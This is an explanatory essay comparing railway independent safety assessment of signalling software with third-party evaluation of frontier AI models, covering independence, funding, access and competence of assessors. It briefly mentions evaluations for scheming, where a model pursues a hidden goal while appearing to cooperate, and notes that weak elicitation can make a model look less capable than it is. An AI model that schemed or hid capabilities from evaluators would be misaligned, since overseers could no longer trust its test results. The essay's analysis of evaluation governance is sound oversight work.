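# Railway independent safety assessment and third-party evaluation of frontier AI models

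## How railways check signalling and how outsiders check AI models

Independent safety assessment is the railway practice of having someone outside a project team judge whether a new system, most often signalling, is safe enough to use. This person or body is called the independent safety assessor, usually shortened to ISA. Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models is a younger practice with a similar aim. Organisations outside an AI developer test its most capable general-purpose models, or examine the company's reasons for thinking them safe to release. European railway standards and laws specify who may act as assessor and what the assessor's report must contain, but AI evaluation has very few such rules so far.

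### What signalling does

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed it cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. Drivers therefore depend on signalling to know whether the line ahead is clear. Traditional signalling divides the line into blocks and admits one train at a time to each. Equipment on the track detects the train, and the signal at the entrance to the block stays red until the train has left.

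Junctions need further protection because points, the movable rails that lead a train from one track to another, could send two trains to the same place or shift while a train passes over them. Interlocking is the logic that prevents this by letting a signal turn green only when the points on the route ahead are locked in the right position and no conflicting route is open. Victorian engineers built interlockings from levers and sliding bars, their successors used electrical relays, and suppliers now use computers. Speed supervision guards against driver mistakes. A computer on the train calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it.

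A driver who sees a green signal has no way of checking it. If the interlocking shows green for a track where another train is standing, the two collide. Designers made older equipment fail-safe, meaning it goes into a safe state when it breaks. For example, a relay that loses power drops open under its own weight, and the signal turns red. This approach does not protect against software faults, because software does not break. Its faults are mistakes in the specification, design or code, so a computer in perfect working order can wrongly show green. These mistakes stay hidden until certain conditions trigger them, and then every copy goes wrong in the same way. Rail engineers call this a systematic failure.

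CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), the European standard for railway software, acknowledges in its introduction that nobody knows how to prove that fairly complex safety software is free of mistakes. (CENELEC is the committee through which 34 European countries agree their electrical standards.) Because testing cannot provide that proof, railways also look at how people made the software and ask an outsider to judge the result.

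### From hazard analysis to entry into service

Suppose a railway company wants a new computer interlocking for a busy station. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, the company is the "proposer" and remains responsible for safety throughout. The regulation applies in full once the proposer decides that the change is significant.

The proposer defines the system and looks for hazards, such as points that move under a train. Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, a guide for the European Union Agency for Railways, sets out three ways to show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable. The proposer can follow an established code of practice, compare the design with a similar reference system, or estimate how often the hazard would occur and how bad the outcome would be. This work produces a set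 of safety requirements, such as keeping the points locked while a train stands on them. A hazard log records each hazard, the decisions about it and progress on the remedy. Engineers also give each safety function a safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that determines how rigorously the supplier must develop it.

The supplier then builds the software, and under EN 50716 it must record by name who fills each role. A requirements manager maintains the requirements, a designer turns them into a design, an implementer writes the code and a tester runs it. The verifier checks each step in turn, such as whether the design covers the rule about locked points and, later, whether the code follows the design. The validator decides whether the finished software meets all its requirements and suits the intended use. Nobody may release the software for operation without the validator's authorisation,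 but the validator and the verifier both belong to the project team.

CENELEC requires an assessor for all software at safety integrity levels 1 to 4, with access to every project document throughout development. The assessor writes a plan that states the scope and the criteria for passing, may watch tests and inspect the work at any stage, evaluates the competence of the staff, and can ask for more checking. At the end, the assessor writes a report with a conclusion and a list of departures from the standard. The assessor must judge both whether the software meets its specified requirements and whether it is fit for its purpose. Fitness for purpose matters because a specification can be wrong, and software that follows a wrong specification perfectly will pass every test that engineers derive from it.

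Meanwhile, the supplier assembles the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A generic safety case covers the interlocking as a product, and a specific one covers its use at a particular station, with that station's track layout. The supplier can then offer the same product to another railway without redoing the whole argument.

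After receiving the assessment report, the proposer signs a declaration that it has all the identified hazards under control. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), trackside signalling cannot enter service until the national safety authority, the public regulator, authorises it. Jovicic explains that the authority may not demand further checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, so it relies heavily on the independent assessor's work.

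The names of the outside bodies are easy to mix up:

- The **independent safety assessor** is a role in the CENELEC standards, and judges whether a system meets its safety requirements and is fit for its purpose.
- The **assessment body** (AsBo) is a role in EU law, and checks whether the proposer has applied the common safety method correctly and reached suitable results.
- The **notified body** checks equipment against the EU's technical specifications for interoperability, the common rules that let trains run across borders.
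- The **national safety authority** gives or refuses permission to put the signalling into service.

One organisation can serve as both assessor and assessment body, and Jovicic sees no need to appoint two for exactly the same work. The assessment body has a wider remit, which covers any significant change, including a reorganisation of staff. It also needs accreditation or official recognition, which the CENELEC standards do not require for an assessor. Britain has kept the same arrangement outside the EU. According to the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, *Managing safety when investing in the rail network*, anyone who plans a significant change to the mainline railway must have an independent assessment body validate the risk assessment.

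### The standards and their current editions

This sequence is based on three CENELEC standards. EN 50126, whose two parts date from 2017, sets out the life cycle of a railway system, from first concept to disposal, and how to manage its reliability and safety throughout. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and what their safety cases must contain, and EN 50716 covers software.

EN 50129 is moving to a new edition, CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), which the committee approved on 20 April 2026 and issued in May. National standards bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, including the 2018 edition. The changes are modest. They revise the requirements for safety qualification tests (trials under operating conditions), software tools and cybersecurity, tidy up the rules on electrical insulation, and add guidance on techniques for Basic Integrity, the grade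 below level 1. Estonia's standards body withdrew the 2018 edition in June 2026, but according to EVS (2018), its catalogue entry for that edition, suppliers can still use the old text to show conformity with the EU directive until the EU amends its official list. Assessors may therefore see safety cases under either edition for some time.

The software standard is further along. In November 2023, EN 50716 replaced EN 50128, the old standard for signalling software, and EN 50657, its counterpart for software on trains. The deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards passed on 30 October 2026. Much of the literature still cites EN 50128, but the difference is often small because CENELEC kept the options for organising a project broadly unchanged and suppliers may keep reusing software they developed under the older standards.

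### Who evaluates frontier models

The companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of the safety testing themselves. A small group of outside organisations, which people in the field usually call evaluators, also tests the models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) sets models technical tasks, including AI research, to find out how much they can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and can bring in national security expertise that private groups lack. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

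An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, is still a useful guide to the main kinds. In automated evaluations, a program puts large sets of questions to the model, and a second model often grades the answers. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a computer system. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, to measure how much difference the model makes.

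All of these depend on elicitation, the search for the prompts, extra training and supporting software that bring out a model's best performance. This is their weak point, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks a skill or only that the evaluators failed to bring it out. The AI Security Institute conceded that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might. Evaluators also have little time. The institute planned to run automated tests that take a few days and to reserve several weeks of expert work for the most worrying results. It thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify that a model is safe.

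Models have become far more capable since then, and the rules have not kept up. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, reports that the field lacks technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities and that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

### Testing a model and reviewing a company's claims

An outsider can test a model with methods of their own choosing, or review the developer's test designs, results and reasoning to judge whether the conclusions follow. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test that is supposed to measure whether a model can help to make a weapon. A reviewer might find that it measures ordinary knowledge of microbiology instead, in which case a score, low or high, is weak evidence about the danger. Replication falls between testing and review, because the evaluator reruns the developer's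 own tests to see whether they give the same results.

Each approach misses things that the other can catch. A reviewer who never uses the model sees how its designers intended the safeguards to work, but may not learn how they behave under attack. A tester may find many ways past the safeguards and still not know whether the company's case for release is sound. Developers also hire outside specialists to build tests for them, which the Frontier Model Forum counts as another kind of third-party assessment. A railway would treat these specialists as part of the project team, whoever employs them, because they help produce the evidence that someone else must judge.

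A railway safety assessor mainly reviews other people's work. Under the CENELEC standards, the assessor's basic way of checking compliance is to inspect documents. The assessor also carries out audits and witnesses tests where appropriate, but the project team runs the tests. Third-party evaluation of AI models began with testing, and its review practices are less settled than its testing practices.

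Most of the material for outsiders to review is in two documents, the safety framework and the risk report. A safety framework is a developer's policy, written in advance, on how it will handle severe risks. It lists capabilities that would be dangerous, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The developer tests whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk report, which is the closest thing AI companies produce to a safety case, applies this approach to actual models. It sets out the threats the developer considered, the evidence from its tests, the safeguards in place and its argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

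### Why compare them

The roles on the two sides match only roughly.

| Task | Signalling | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for safety | Proposer, with its supplier | Developer |
| Checking inside the project | Verifier and validator | Developer's own testing teams |
| Judging from outside | Assessor or assessment body | Evaluator, if the developer engages one |
| Making the argument for safety | Safety case | Risk report |
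| Permitting use | National safety authority | Usually the developer itself |

Railway signalling is a useful comparison for AI because rail engineers have already had to work out what else can justify trust in software when nobody can prove it free of faults. Some of their answers are organisational and do not obviously depend on the technology, such as how much information assessors can access. A railway assessor is allowed to see every project document, while the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving outside assessors only the minimum information necessary, to protect trade secrets and security. This difference comes from the rules rather than the nature of the software, though there may be good reasons for it.

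Few authors have worked out the parallel with rail directly, so most of it is analogy. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that other industries have many standards on verification, validation and accreditation, but leaves mapping them onto AI to a later publication. The analogy is weakest on specification. CENELEC's 2024 draft of the new EN 50129 defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with "the specified safety requirements". For an interlocking, engineers can write those requirements down, for example that a set of points must stay locked while a train stands on it. Nobody has written a comparable list for a model that will answer almost any question and carry out almost any task.

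## Making the assessor independent

The rules on independence depend less on a written specification than any other railway rules, because they concern people, reporting lines and money rather than the product. In EN 50716, CENELEC gives two reasons for them. People in separate roles are less likely to share a misconception or make the same mistake, and people who judge safety should be free of pressure from colleagues, managers and commercial interests. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the other, since an assessor with no financial tie to a supplier may still have learned the trade there and make the same assumptions as its designers.

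### Separation from the project

Software at safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 must have an independent safety assessor, whom either the supplier or the customer may appoint. The assessor may work for the supplier, the customer or a third party, but not in the project team. CENELEC requires the assessor to be organisationally independent of everyone with another role in the project and to have the authority to carry out the assessment. A supplier may therefore use one of its own employees to assess a SIL 4 interlocking, provided that this person works in a part of the company that is separate from the project.

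Inside the project, the required separation grows with the level.

| Level | Rules on separation |
|---|---|
| Every level, including Basic Integrity | The verifier and validator may not write the requirements, design or code. The validator may not be the project manager, and may neither manage nor report to the people who write the requirements, design or code. |
| Added at SIL 1 to 4 | Nobody may act as tester for a software component whose requirements, design or code they wrote. If a verifier or validator does testing work, someone else with a checking role must review it. |
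| Added at SIL 3 and 4 | The validator may not report to the project manager. If a validator does verification work, a second validator must review it. |

The reporting line matters because a project manager has a deadline and a budget to meet, and the validator can refuse to release the software. At SIL 1 and 2, a validator may have to refuse a release that their own boss wants. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator tells the project manager their decision but reports to someone else. The verifier and validator should also stay the same throughout the project, and the project must document and justify any change. CENELEC's stated aim is continuity, but the rule also makes it harder to replace a validator who keeps finding problems.

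The assessor needs the same degree of independence at SIL 1 as at SIL 4. More dangerous functions require greater separation only between the people working within the project.

### Types A, B and C

An assessment body under EU law must also meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect things, whether products, installations or processes. The 2012 edition sorts these organisations into three types:

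- **Type A** is a fully separate body. It has no part in designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining the items it inspects or competing ones, and no link to a company that does, if the link could influence the result.
- **Type B** is an in-house unit that inspects only for its own parent organisation.
- **Type C** also belongs to an organisation with an interest in the items, but may work for outsiders. It must keep inspection apart from its other activities, and as a rule the same person may not both design and inspect an item.

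The current edition, which ISO (2026) published in March, has only type A and type "non-A". *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, matches the non-A rules to the old ones for type C. The non-A rules allow one person to both design and inspect an item only if the inspection scheme explicitly permits it and the result is not compromised. The older types will remain in use for some time, because inspection bodies have three years to change over, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body, UKAS.

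Both editions treat impartiality separately from independence. Independence concerns an inspector's ties to other organisations and comes in grades, while every inspection body must be impartial, meaning that it judges fairly. According to NATA, no body may let commercial or financial pressure compromise its judgement, or pay its staff in a way that influences the results.

The EU accepts all three types for railway work, provided the assessment body has had no part in the design, risk assessment, risk management, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance of the system in question. A type C body may therefore belong to the company building an interlocking, as long as the body itself did not work on it. Jovicic calls accepting type C crucial for the sector, because some fields of railway engineering have few experts and a company cannot always find the right ones outside. Jovicic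 argues that in such cases technical competence may matter more than full independence, because the aim is a good assessment.

The argument is reasonable, but it justifies an in-house assessor only where experts are scarce. Yet the proposer may appoint any body that meets the criteria, including an in-house one, even where suitable outsiders exist.

### Why the assessor may not suggest a remedy

An assessment body must report any fault it finds, but may not tell the proposer how to fix it. If the body found that a set of points could move under a train and recommended a particular locking circuit, the supplier might build that circuit, and the body would then have to judge its own idea.

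Jovicic allows the assessment body to give general advice that would apply to any broadly similar project, such as how to interpret a standard, what good safety management looks like or the implications of choosing a certain technology. The body may not say which design to adopt, which technology to use or how to reduce a specific hazard. The "recommendations" section of its report may include only observations and general advice. As a result, the person who understands a fault best may not be allowed to suggest how to fix it. Railways can manage with this restriction because the proposer has its own safety engineers, can consult codes of practice and can hire a different consultant.

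The rules on money are looser. Unless the law names a particular body, the proposer chooses the assessment body, signs a contract with it and normally pays it. The body must be free of financial incentives that could affect its judgement, but a proposer who dislikes its conclusions can still hire another body for the next project.

The proposer has less control over the assessment itself. The assessment body decides which risks to examine in depth, regardless of how the proposer ranks them. It can also withhold the details of its strategy so that the proposer does not concentrate on the areas the body plans to check.

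### Who controls an evaluation of a frontier model

A railway that makes a significant change must use an assessment body, although it can choose which one. AI developers can usually decide whether to be assessed at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes much stricter outside scrutiny, found that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have substantial leverage over the terms. Several of its authors work for evaluators, which would gain from the wider auditing it recommends, but developers' own documents support it on this point. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessment as something its member companies use "where appropriate".

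The main exception is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed.

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from other donors and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder Barnes explains that this policy is expensive to maintain because METR has to compete with the developers for staff. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in donor commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. It does accept large amounts of free model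 use from the companies, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, on the grounds that a healthy profession needs proper pay. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and turns down other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company must not take part in evaluating it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash or free model use, though some decline, and no payment depends on the findings.

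Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds removes only the crudest incentive. Brundage and colleagues point out that the evaluator may still believe that its next contract, or its access to the next model, depends on a favourable finding. METR's policy deals with the contract but cannot deal with access, because the developer controls it.

Developers also largely control the timing. Evaluators rarely see a model more than a few weeks before its launch, and sometimes have only days, whereas a railway assessment body should start work at the earliest appropriate stage of the project. Control over scope is more mixed. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods. By default, though, it gives them models it intends to release, and it provides deeper access, such as a version without safeguards, only when it considers this necessary.

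The developer's power over its assessors is easiest to see in publication. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. The contract extracts it has released define "confidential" broadly enough to cover unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work with them and the terms of the contract. One extract exempts results that researchers obtain from a publicly available version. These terms give the developer the most control over publication before release, when a bad result could still influence the decision to launch.

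Railway assessors and AI evaluators both keep their clients' information confidential. The difference is that a railway assessor's report has consequences outside the company. If the proposer rejects one of the report's conclusions, it must justify this in writing. The national safety authority relies on a declaration that the proposer bases partly on the report, and can complain to the accreditation body if the assessment was poor.

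METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk that AI agents would cause harm inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR still had to bargain for these terms, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

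### Evaluators who also advise

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the railway ban on assessors proposing solutions, and developers sometimes ask evaluators to propose them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, its staff retrained the model to bring out harmful abilities and see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This took more computing infrastructure than most outsiders have, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review the experiment instead of repeating it. METR and others made recommendations. OpenAI changed the experiment to adopt some of them and published its reasons for rejecting others.

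Under Jovicic's test, this was specific advice because it concerned one company's evidence about one model. An evaluator that later judged that evidence would partly be judging its own suggestions. But the advice improved the experiment. AI developers also have fewer other sources of advice than railways do, because the field has few agreed standards and many of the people who know how to run such tests work for evaluators. A strict ban would work better if one outside organisation could advise the developer and another could judge its evidence.

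METR has also influenced the rules by which developers judge themselves. It prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since built their safety policies on that idea. This work is closer to helping write a code of practice than to designing a product, and Jovicic would probably allow it as general guidance, but it gives METR a reason to think well of the approach.

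Selling other services to the client is a more familiar danger. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues. Enron collapsed after a fraud that Andersen had not exposed. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep assurance strictly separate from consulting. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the companies they audit.

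They would relax some of these rules because experts are scarce. Only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of evaluation, and many specialists own shares in private AI companies that they cannot easily sell. A recent employee of a developer might therefore take on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. Jovicic reasons the same way about type C bodies, but they add that the auditor should justify any such exception and disclose it prominently, which rail does not require.

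### Three arrangements under the ISO types

The ISO types fit AI evaluation imperfectly, but they do separate ties that people tend to lump together.

| Arrangement | ISO type | Acceptable under the railway condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal safety team | B or C at best; non-A since 2026 | No, if it helped to assess or reduce the model's risks |
| Contracted evaluator | Probably A | Yes, if it did not help to design the safeguards or assess the risks for the developer |
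| Government institute | A if separate from departments that buy, use or regulate AI; otherwise non-A | Yes, if it keeps evaluation apart from its other functions |

An internal safety team cannot be type A because it belongs to the company that trains the model. If it runs the tests and helps write the risk report, it is doing part of the risk assessment, so under railway practice it could not also be the model's independent assessor. A separate internal audit unit that had done none of this work could qualify as type B or C. Brundage and colleagues would still reject it, because they consider internal auditors too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. Their position is stricter than the railway rule, but justified, because a national safety authority provides a further check on a railway's in-house assessor, while an AI developer usually makes the final decision itself.

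A contracted evaluator such as Apollo Research is a separate organisation from the developers it evaluates. Charging them a fee does not disqualify it from type A, but the terms of its contract might. As NATA summarises the rule, type A excludes a body if another company can influence the outcome of an inspection, including through contractual control. OpenAI's right to approve publications comes close to such influence but probably does not amount to it, because the evaluator can still tell OpenAI whatever it found. A type A body also may not use the items it inspects, or competing ones. This rule fits AI badly because evaluators use frontier models in their everyday work, and an accreditation body would have to decide whether such use counts.

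The UK AI Security Institute looks the most independent of the three, since it is publicly funded and has no product to sell. On a strict reading, it might still fail to qualify as type A, because the rule requires independence from purchasers and regulators as well as manufacturers, and governments buy AI, use it and make laws about it. Rail has dealt with a similar problem where a state lets its national safety authority act as an assessment body. Jovicic explains that the authority must show that this work is independent of its other functions. Even with that separation, a government institute depends on developers' cooperation for access, unless the law guarantees it.

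### Proposals to change who pays

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have to move on from a company after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025, and capital spending has risen steeply since then.

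Such a fund would weaken the link between an evaluator's findings and its future fees, but it would not necessarily make evaluators independent of the developers as a group. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions remained voluntary, companies that disliked the results could stop paying.

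A compulsory levy would avoid that problem. Brundage and colleagues list it among several options, along with payment by regulators, insurers or large business customers. They see particular promise in insurers, who lose money when an evaluator understates a risk. But some insurers already exclude harm from AI, and an insurer that doesn't cover such harm has no reason to pay for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of the alternatives works and recommended none of them, although they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

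Governments could also do more of the assessment themselves. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can match private salaries or keep up with the technology, and they do not want a single institution to hold so much power over AI. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. Their own figures show that a government can build a capable evaluator with public money, at least in one country. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, compared with roughly 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

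Railway assessors have long been paid by the companies whose work they judge, and Europe relies on their reports. This is an obvious objection to all these schemes, since it shows that client payment does not by itself make an assessment unreliable. But paying an assessor gives a railway client less influence. The client cannot go without an assessor, withhold project documents or ask its assessor for design advice, and an assessor that is too lenient risks losing its accreditation. AI developers that pay their evaluators face few of these limits.

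A railway assessment body can work anywhere in the EU, for any railway or supplier, while an AI evaluator may have only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues report that in other professions, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator funded by fees would need at least seven clients, paying equal amounts, to stay under the 15% limit, and there are barely that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. Financial auditing is also a warning against relying on legal duties alone. American law later restricted the consulting that had compromised Enron's auditor, but auditors still depended on the companies that hired them.

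Fixed rights of access would probably do more to make AI evaluators independent than a new source of funding. METR takes no fees from developers, but it still had to negotiate with four of them over what it could see and publish. A pooled fund would not remove the need for such negotiations unless the companies paying into it also had to give its evaluators access on standard terms.

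## Showing that the assessor is competent

An assessor who is fully independent and has access to every document can still miss a dangerous fault through ignorance. Railway standards therefore list what an assessor must know. EU law also requires assessment bodies to prove their competence to a national authority.

### What an assessor must be able to judge

An annex to EN 50716 gives the assessor twelve responsibilities and nine key competencies. Besides the software itself, CENELEC expects the assessor to evaluate the supplier's quality management, its checking and testing, and its control of versions and changes, including evidence that staff follow the procedures. Version control matters because if a supplier tests one version of an interlocking program and installs another, the test results are for a version that is not in use. The assessor must also judge how much risk each departure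 from the requirements creates, and state any restrictions on use.

The competencies concern judgement more than technique. A tester must be able to choose the most suitable way of testing a program, whereas an assessor must be able to tell whether the project used a suitable one. The assessor must understand the technology, the safety principles of the field and the environment in which the software will run, and be able to combine different kinds of evidence into one opinion. The list does not require a degree, an examination or a minimum number of years. The requirement for experience in safety principles is oddly loose, because the assessor must "have / strive to continually gain" enough of it, and on a literal reading someone who is still trying would pass.

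The supplier must keep records of the project staff's knowledge, qualifications, experience and training so that the assessor can judge their competence. Each person must have either the assessor's confirmation or a certificate showing that they are fit for the role. They must then show that they are keeping their skills up, such as with a logbook of regular work and further training. Their competence matters because the assessor relies on evidence they produce. For example, a tester who misunderstands the rules for locking points may write tests that a faulty interlocking passes.

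### Three fields, and the railway as a whole

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires every assessment body to be competent in three fields:

- **The technology.** The body must know the parts of the railway that the change affects.
- **Risk assessment.** It must know the standard methods of safety analysis and have experience of using them.
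- **Management systems.** It must know how to apply safety and quality management systems correctly, or how to audit them.

These requirements, in Annex II of the regulation, are too broad for accreditors to check consistently. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use Nr 03*, from the agency's cooperation group for assessment bodies, gives more detail. To assess signalling, a body needs expertise in electrical, software and mechanical engineering, and knowledge of the CENELEC standards and of how railways maintain the equipment. Its experts should know the dangerous failures typical of the technology, such as a cab screen that freezes and keeps showing an old speed, or relay contacts that stick.

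The agency nevertheless gives most weight to risk assessment. An assessment body needs enough technical knowledge to follow the supplier's documents, interpret the supplier's risk assessment and form its own view of how safe the system will be, but it does not have to match the expertise of the supplier's engineers. The agency would rather have one team member with a good grasp of the whole system than the best expert in a single part of it, since the team can call in specialists. It also expects assessors to recognise the limits of their own knowledge and to stop and consult a colleague when in doubt.

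Assessing effects on the railway as a whole requires a separate competence, called system safe integration. A body accredited for signalling can assess how the parts of an on-board speed-control computer fit together and how the computer connects to the brakes, but nothing beyond that connection. If the computer's antenna must sit a certain distance from the front of the train and engineers have to move other equipment to make room, someone competent in rolling stock must assess that move. A body accredited for system safe integration needs less knowledge of each part but a broader understanding of how the parts interact, including how a change to one part could endanger unchanged parts.

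### How an assessment body proves its competence

An assessment body can obtain either accreditation from its country's national accreditation body or recognition from another authority that the state chooses, under the same criteria. Jovicic explains that recognition is mainly for in-house assessment bodies. The national safety authority already examines a railway company's safety management system, so it can check the company's assessment body at the same time. For suppliers and consultancies, Jovicic sees no particular reason to prefer recognition.

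The railway agency expects the accreditor, at a minimum, to examine the evidence of staff competence, interview a sample of staff chosen by the accreditor, and either review past reports or watch the assessment body at work. Staff can show competence through formal education, practical experience or both. The assessment body as a whole must have the required competence, so no single assessor needs all of it. The body may hire outside experts to work under its own management system and, in exceptional cases, subcontract part of an assessment. It must also hold accreditation for the subcontracted part, and it remains responsible for the result.

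Accreditation covers only the areas that a body has declared. *Railway Systems and Interoperability*, a description of services from the Slovenian assessment body SIQ, lists energy supply, trackside and on-board signalling, locomotives and passenger rolling stock, and safe integration. It does not list infrastructure, so a railway planning a new bridge would need a different assessor. The railway agency publishes the names and areas of accredited and recognised bodies in a public database, ERADIS. National authorities must report changes within a month.

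Accreditors and recognition bodies regularly check assessors after approving them, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw approval if an assessor no longer meets the criteria. Recognition lasts for five years at most or, for some in-house bodies, until the company's safety certificate expires. National accreditation bodies also evaluate one another through a European association, and the railway agency organises similar reviews among recognition bodies. Without these reviews, a lenient accreditor in one country could approve weak assessors for the whole EU.

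The regulation allows one exception. If other countries will not have to accept the risk assessment, the proposer may appoint a body without accreditation or recognition. That body must still be competent, independent and impartial, and the national safety authority must agree to any relaxation of the other criteria. The law does not specify who should check the body's competence. Jovicic therefore wants railways to use the exception rarely and the assessment report to list the relaxed requirements.

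An assessor appointed only under the CENELEC standards does not have to prove competence to any authority, so an accredited assessment body does not have to accept the assessor's report. It can insist on verifying the assessor's competence, independence and methods, or on further checks. For the European Train Control System, the EU's common system for supervising trains, the technical specification that Jovicic quotes requires an assessment body even on projects that follow the CENELEC standards. That body must be competent in both signalling and the safe integration of the system. On a project that needs only a CENELEC assessor, the customer has to decide whether the assessor is good enough.

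### What the EU asks of AI evaluators

Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. According to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the drafters discussed dropping outside evaluation but kept it as a requirement for the most capable models.

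Signatories must arrange for "adequately qualified" independent evaluators to test these models for systemic risk, meaning severe, large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the conditions. Evaluators need relevant academic or professional technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. They should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The description of competence is much shorter than the railway lists and comes closest to the first of the three railway fields, the technology.

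A developer may go without an outside evaluator if it has shown the model to be comparably safe to an existing one, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Railways also accept comparison with a proven system as an argument for safety, but an assessment body still has to check the comparison. A railway whose own country has no suitable body is not exempt from assessment either, since it can use one from abroad. The AI exception for a failed search is understandable in a small field, but it is hard to police. A developer and the Commission may disagree about who counts as qualified, and no public register exists under the code to settle the matter.

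The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests do not by themselves establish whether an evaluator was qualified or whether a developer searched hard enough for a qualified one. The office also has few people for technical checks. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, about a third as many as the technical staff at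 the UK AI Security Institute.

### Steps towards accreditation

The AI Office has begun to consider what should make an evaluator "qualified". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. A workshop can help define the criteria, but accreditation also needs an authority that tests evaluators against them and withdraws approval from those that fall short.

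In July 2025 ISO published the standard ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Accreditors can use it to judge whether an auditor can check a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures. This work corresponds to the management field in the railway rules, and an auditor could do it very well without knowing how to test a frontier model.

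Developers are also trying to influence the standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends what evaluators should test and report, and is meant to inform national and international standards. Although it covers the quality of evaluations rather than the qualifications of evaluators, it is a useful guide to the skills they need. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its models, but the mistakes the playbook describes can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

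### A competence list for one job

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives people without laboratory training no substantial help in making a biological weapon. It offers three pieces of evidence: low scores on a set of biology questions, a study comparing novices with and without the model, and tests of a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The developer asks an outside organisation to review the claim. A competence list for this job, modelled on the railway ones, might look like this:

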